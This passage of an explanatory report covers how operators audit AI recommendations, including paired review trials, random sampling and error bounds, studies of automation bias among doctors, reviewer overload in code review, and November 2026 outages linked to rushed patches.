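4. Use these results to estimate the probability that replacing the remaining cases would correct more errors. Switch if it is at least 95% and at least three pairs weren't ties. Keep the old queue if it is below 5%. Otherwise review more pairs, and keep the old queue if the answer is still unclear when the trial has used about half of the budget.
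5. If 25 pairs were enough, spend 308 reviews on the remaining cases from the winning side and 642 on the rest of the uncertainty queue. With the 50 trial reviews, that makes 1,000.

The trial uses 25 reviews that would otherwise have gone to cases near the end of the queue. The net gain is the number of errors among the trial candidates, minus the number among the 25 displaced cases, plus any gain from switching the other 308 reviews. Suppose the trial candidates contain ten errors and the displaced cases five, and the remaining candidates contain 120 errors compared with 40 in the cases they replace. PairAudit then corrects 10 − 5 + 80 = 85 more errors than the old queue. If the trial candidates contained only one error and PairAudit kept the old queue for the other 308 reviews, it would correct four fewer.

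Tao and Jiang tested the method on four collections of network data, each time leaving one kind of attack out of the detector's training. The budget was 10% of the cases. The numbers of corrected errors are averages over many runs:

| Data and new attack | Reviews | Corrected by uncertainty queue | Corrected by PairAudit | Gain | Trial's share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | 46% | 5.7% |
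| CICIDS2017, DoS Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 72% | 5.0% |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | 77% | 5.1% |
| TON-IoT, XSS | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | 21% | 6.9% |

These gains already account for the resources the trial used, and they came mostly from correcting errors about the new attacks. On X-IIoTID, PairAudit corrected 461 more errors about the new attack but 121 fewer about familiar activity.

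PairAudit switched queues in all 21,600 of these runs, so switching without a trial would have worked too. The trial helped in a separate test on a network of physics coauthors, where the candidates were worse than the cases they would have replaced. PairAudit rejected them after 66 reviews in every run and corrected 1,097 errors on average, compared with 863 if it had switched without a trial and 1,120 if it had left the queue alone.

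The evidence is somewhat limited because Tao and Jiang chose the four main tests retrospectively, and the many runs reuse the same attacks in different random orders. Trust Score, an older and simpler ranking, corrected more errors than PairAudit on CICIDS2017 and TON-IoT but did worse than the uncertainty queue on the other two. The 95% figure comes from a statistical model and doesn't guarantee that the switch will help.

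Nobody has tested PairAudit on recommended repairs, so what follows is inference. The paired trial should be the easiest part to apply, because it works with any proposed queue. An operator could test whether to replace a third of the uncertainty queue with motherboard swaps that the system is sure about. But PairAudit gives all errors the same value, so the operator would have to score pairs by the money saved and change the decision rule to match. PairAudit also assumes that the reviewer always finds the right answer, which is sometimes impossible from a server's logs.

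### Why some reviews should be random

A targeted queue can't show how often the system is wrong overall. In the first example, if experts review all 50 motherboard swaps and find two wrong, the error rate for swaps is 4%. They haven't reviewed the other 950 recommendations, so between 2 and 952 of the week's 1,000 could be wrong. Because this queue contains only costly actions, its error rate is far too low to use for the whole system. A queue of the riskiest cases would usually give a rate that is too high.

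Adding a random sample solves the problem. Suppose the experts use their other 50 reviews on recommendations that software picks at random from the 950, and find 14 wrong. Each of those 50 represents 19 recommendations, so the estimated number of errors is 2 + 14 × 19 = 268, or about 27% of the total. Off-policy evaluation uses the same inverse-probability weighting. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, but a few more weeks of sampling would reduce it. In this example, the random reviews prevent about $1,100 less in losses than 50 reviews of reseats would.

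Operators can also use random checks to decide when to enlarge the queue. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reviews every decision with a confidence below a threshold and a random share of the rest, then adjusts the threshold after each error it finds. Suppose the goal is to leave at most 10% of errors unreviewed, the random share is 5%, and the step size is 0.01. An error found by a random check raises the threshold by 0.17, because it probably represents many others that nobody saw. An error found below the threshold lowers it by only 0.001.

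This works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated or the system changes over time, because the random checks keep finding confident errors. In most of the tests, the share of errors that went unreviewed stayed close to the target. But the mathematical guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With the settings above, that share is guaranteed to be within 12 percentage points of the target only after 1,000 errors, reviewed or not. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer another version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. After 10,000 decisions, this share can exceed the limit by at most 1.2 percentage points. Both versions assume that the reviewer is always right.

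### Three hundred reviews without an error

Suppose experts check 300 randomly chosen recommendations and find nothing wrong. The system could still make mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 correct recommendations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The error rate is therefore probably below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of reviews gives an approximation of this upper limit. A system that makes 10,000 recommendations a year could still make up to about 100 wrong ones at that rate.

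The bound applies to all recommendations together. If 5% of them are motherboard swaps, a sample of 300 will contain about 15. If all 15 are correct, the error rate for swaps is probably below 18%, but the operator can't tell whether it is below the 1% review threshold. An operator who wants to stop reviewing every swap needs about 300 reviewed swaps without an error, which would take six weeks at 50 a week.

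All of this assumes that the experts would have noticed any error in front of them. If they miss a share *m* of wrong recommendations, the sample only limits the errors they would notice, and the auditor has to divide the bound by 1 − *m*:

| Share of wrong recommendations missed | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 5.0% |

Reviewers who miss half of all errors would have to approve 600 recommendations in a row to support the 1% bound. Even this correction assumes that all errors are equally easy to notice. If reviewers always accept needless module swaps because they have made the same swap for years, they will approve every one in the sample, however large the sample is.

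## How well people catch bad recommendations

A run of clean reviews proves little if the reviewers miss many errors. Researchers measure how often people miss errors by giving them deliberately wrong advice, and many of the recent experiments involve doctors. Operators of AI systems also rely on people to catch errors. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. Nineteen of them had AI agents in use, and none of the 19 let agents take high-risk actions without a person involved. Only four of the 25 had tested their response to an incident involving AI.

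### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an AI system recommends replacing memory module 3 in a failed server, and a technician has to approve the swap. The technician needs to see the error messages, temperatures and earlier repairs, as well as the system's summary of them. If the summary attributes the failure to module 3 but leaves out the same errors on module 4, the technician could miss a fault in the motherboard.

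The technician also has to judge the repair independently, which takes knowledge of these machines and enough time to think. A technician who couldn't have chosen a repair without the system can only check whether its explanation sounds reasonable.

To foresee side effects, a reviewer needs to know things such as which customers are using the machine and how many similar servers are already out of service, but an approval screen may show none of this. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a software patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

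The technician must also be free to refuse. Technicians are more likely to approve a doubtful swap if refusing requires a written justification while approving takes one click, or if a manager counts completed repairs.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Reviewers can accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it, leads people to accept wrong recommendations. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also describes errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a technician might leave a failing module in place because the system recommended no action on it.

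The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers approve, is easy to calculate but measures neither error. Suppose three reviewers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| C | 60 | 20 | 80% |

Reviewer A makes no mistakes. Reviewer B accepts 80% of both correct and incorrect recommendations, which is no better than approving at random. Reviewer C rejects only correct recommendations. An auditor can tell them apart only by finding out which recommendations were correct. A rising acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading the recommendations.

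### Doctors given wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial to measure automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers offered half of the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half a set with errors inserted into three of the six.

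The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives average diagnostic scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the errors.

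A single wrong recommendation probably lowered scores more than these averages suggest, because only three of the altered group's six cases contained an error. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, scores on the cases with errors must have fallen by about 28 points. Some doctors may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

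However, the trial had no group working without ChatGPT. In the three altered cases, doctors received bad advice and also lost good advice, and the trial can't separate the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy to significantly below baseline, so the advice in that study did harm beyond the loss of help.

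*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested errors that a model made on its own. In this study of skin disease, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, and could change each answer after seeing the one from a system called CORA and the medical sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

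Chanda and colleagues then looked at cases in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. These cases show whether people take good advice and resist bad advice. The results depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one cited source supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | Good response | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
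| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because the researchers didn't assign them at random. A wrong answer that a source seems to support may be more plausible even without the citation. The 35% comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% interval from 17% to 53%.

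Reports of automation bias also use different denominators. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The dermatology physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right and cases in which the expert was already wrong. As a share of all 736 decisions, the physicians' rate is 2.3%. An auditor should ask for the rate among cases in which the error was possible.

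Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate in the pathology study, but when experts did follow wrong advice, their mistakes were larger under time pressure. Because there were so few such cases, the researchers reported this only as a description of the data.

Choosing a repair resembles choosing a treatment more than making a diagnosis. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested physicians' treatment decisions in two experiments. An AI system classified fictitious patients as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a medicine. In fact, all the patients were equally sensitive. The physicians could have learned this from the results of the treatments they gave, but they had difficulty doing so. If technicians have the same difficulty, seeing a recommended repair fail several times may not make them doubt the next one.

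An older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found much larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A reviewer who has just seen a long run of good recommendations may be in a similar position, although the experiment used a simulated system.

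Experience seems to help in other settings too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice.

Doctors also pass up good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it must have left much of its good advice unused.

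Later trials were more favorable. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using GPT-4 in a 2025 trial scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

### Advice in working clinics

Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI advice in ordinary practice. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of the care in Kenya. They had to press a button to get advice from an earlier version of Penda's tool, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. A later version read their notes automatically and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

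Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, cite a study of about 40,000 patient visits at Penda in which a tool almost identical to theirs improved record-keeping and reduced diagnostic and treatment errors. They ran a randomized trial to find out whether patients also did better. Software turned the AI on for 52 clinical officers and off for 51, and researchers followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. They counted treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

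Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic treating 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the others. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit.

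A panel of Kenyan physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases.

At least 634 of these 716 unjustified responses were to advice that the panel considered good, since only 82 alerts got a neutral or unfavorable rating. The most common error was therefore to set aside good advice, at least in part, which a test for automation bias alone would have missed. Some clinical officers may have had reasons they didn't write down, since they, unlike the panel, had seen the patient.

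In the same trial, the odds that a patient's record contained an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI. But clinical officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so a better plan in the record doesn't prove that the patient received better treatment. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool fell outside its scope, and the clinical officers kept full authority over every decision.

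Another trial tested for such copying directly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely distinguish physicians' notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is weak evidence of how physicians respond to wrong advice, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

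### Deciding first, explanations and warnings

A reviewer who writes down a repair before seeing the system's recommendation has an independent opinion to compare with it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced overreliance, but *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of people matching photographs of faces, calls the evidence preliminary.

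People who decide before seeing an AI's recommendation can still abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Every dermatology physician recorded an answer before seeing CORA's, yet they gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA wrongly contradicted it. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer immediately, so it couldn't measure how much worse physicians would have done without deciding first.

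The method also helps the auditor, because it records what the reviewer would have done alone. Its main drawback is that reviews take longer. If they take twice as long, experts who could check 100 recommendations can check only 50. The method is also impractical with some tools. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received suggestions while they were still questioning the patient, before they had gathered enough information to decide.

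Explanations only sometimes help people catch bad recommendations. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In another study, explanations that contained errors still made physicians agree more with the AI's diagnoses. According to a source cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For a server with a suspected fault in memory module 3, a pointer to the log line that names the module should therefore be more useful than a fluent paragraph about memory faults, because the technician can check the line in seconds.

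There is better evidence that warnings about uncertainty help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

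The trial can't show which part of the display helped. The ratings for each case were averages from three other language models, which may have recognized the planted errors more easily than they would mistakes that language models commonly share. Penda's experience also suggests that a colored signal isn't enough. Red alerts drew clinical officers' attention to critical concerns, but the officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of the alerts.

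### A second reviewer and planted errors

Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two people miss different errors. Suppose each misses 30% of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. But suppose 20% of wrong recommendations are so convincing that everyone misses them, and each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each person still misses 30% overall, but both miss about 21%. A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may add even less, so the two should record their decisions separately. They could also work from different evidence, with one reading the logs and the other inspecting the server.

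Operators can measure reviewers' vigilance as the trials did, by planting errors. Software occasionally adds a recommendation that experts know to be wrong, and the operator counts how many of these the reviewers accept. If they accept six out of 20, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with an approximate 95% interval from 10% to 50%. If they accept 30 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 21% and 39%. An operator who plants five errors a week needs 20 weeks to reach 100.

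The auditor can use the rate at which reviewers miss planted errors to correct the error bound from a run of clean reviews, but only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the system's real ones. Experts should therefore copy the planted errors from past mistakes. The operator should also include difficult recommendations known to be right, because otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unusual.

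When an operator plants wrong recommendations to test reviewers, software must block any planted repair that a reviewer approves, and the operator must keep the planted cases out of the repair record. The frequency of planted errors also matters, because people who meet an error only once in several hundred cases may be less alert than those in the Pakistani trial, where three of the six recommendations were wrong.

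### Twice as many changes to review

Even good reviewers may become less careful when their workload doubles. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging adds it to the main code. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI.

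The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. Review changed considerably over the same period:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
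| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

Reviewers gave AI-written changes some scrutiny. After adjusting for size, pull requests labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month.

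He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The rate is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers who approve everything without reading it will also keep it high. The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, declined slightly, which is better evidence because a large increase in serious faults should lead to more reversals.

The revert rate can stay flat while more defects go unnoticed. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, 50 of them defective. Reviewers stop 30, and developers notice and revert 10 of the other 20 within a month. Later, developers submit 2,000 changes, 100 of them defective. Reviewers are busier and stop only 20, and because fewer people have read the code, developers notice and revert only 20 of the other 80. Developers revert about 1% of merged changes both times, but unnoticed defects rise from 10 to 60.

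He and colleagues also checked whether developers made more repairs after merging AI-written changes. In the two weeks after a merge, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code, but the data didn't show whether a fix concerned the same file. The researchers interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that counting reverts and fixes misses some defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code.

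The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, but other work also finds gaps in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organizations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a review from someone other than their author. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For a group of contributors called fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

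*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors working with AI closed most of their pull requests without an explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, they may need more time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

AI can help reviewers understand a change, but it may not solve the problem of having too much to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but the survey didn't support the idea that this removes the difficulties of a high review volume. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI because they were already overloaded with reviews.

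### The outages of November 2026

A rush of software patches may have contributed to several outages in the United States in mid-November 2026. AI tools had helped find many of the flaws the patches were meant to fix. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to outages at banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency.

The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, repeats that report, including a congressional official's remark that organizations were installing more patches at once than their systems were designed for. Tangermann's headline calls the claim an admission, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, writes that the banks and the agency "reportedly"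 said it.

Organizations and other news reports gave more specific causes. Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, includes statements from Microsoft and the NSA, and Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) lists the outages one by one:

| Outage | Cause given | Link to rushed patches |
|---|---|---|
| NSA internal network | Trouble during scheduled maintenance, according to the NSA | Warner's office; a former official, Anne Neuberger, suspected it |
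| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug, according to Protos | Warner's office, speaking of the banks together |
| Microsoft 365 | Server problems, according to Microsoft; a hidden software bug, according to Protos | General statements only |
| Nationwide halt to flights | A contractor's router is the main suspect, according to Protos | General statements only |
| Apple's iCloud and App Store | A software update, according to Protos | None specific to Apple |

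The explanations don't necessarily conflict. The NSA's maintenance could have included urgent patches, and a patch could have triggered JPMorgan's bug, but neither account establishes this. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) describes the causes as still unclear and reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee there was no indication so far that the outages were related. Officials were more confident that there had been no cyberattack, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain of it.

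Even if a rushed patch caused an outage, an AI system may not have recommended the patch. AI can diagnose a flaw while engineers at the software's maker write the patch and the customer decides when to install it. Forlini notes that it is unclear what information the AI tools gave the people who approved the fixes. An auditor would need to know who or what found the flaw, wrote the patch and chose the installation date, and what tests the patch passed. An outage would count as a failure to catch a bad AI recommendation only if AI had proposed the patch or its timing.

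There is clearer evidence that reviewers are under pressure. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 software vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Business Times. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors working to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime.

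Some patches are more urgent than others, though. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363. Operators can't know in advance exactly which flaws attackers will use, but they can install the most urgent patches quickly and give reviewers more time for the rest.
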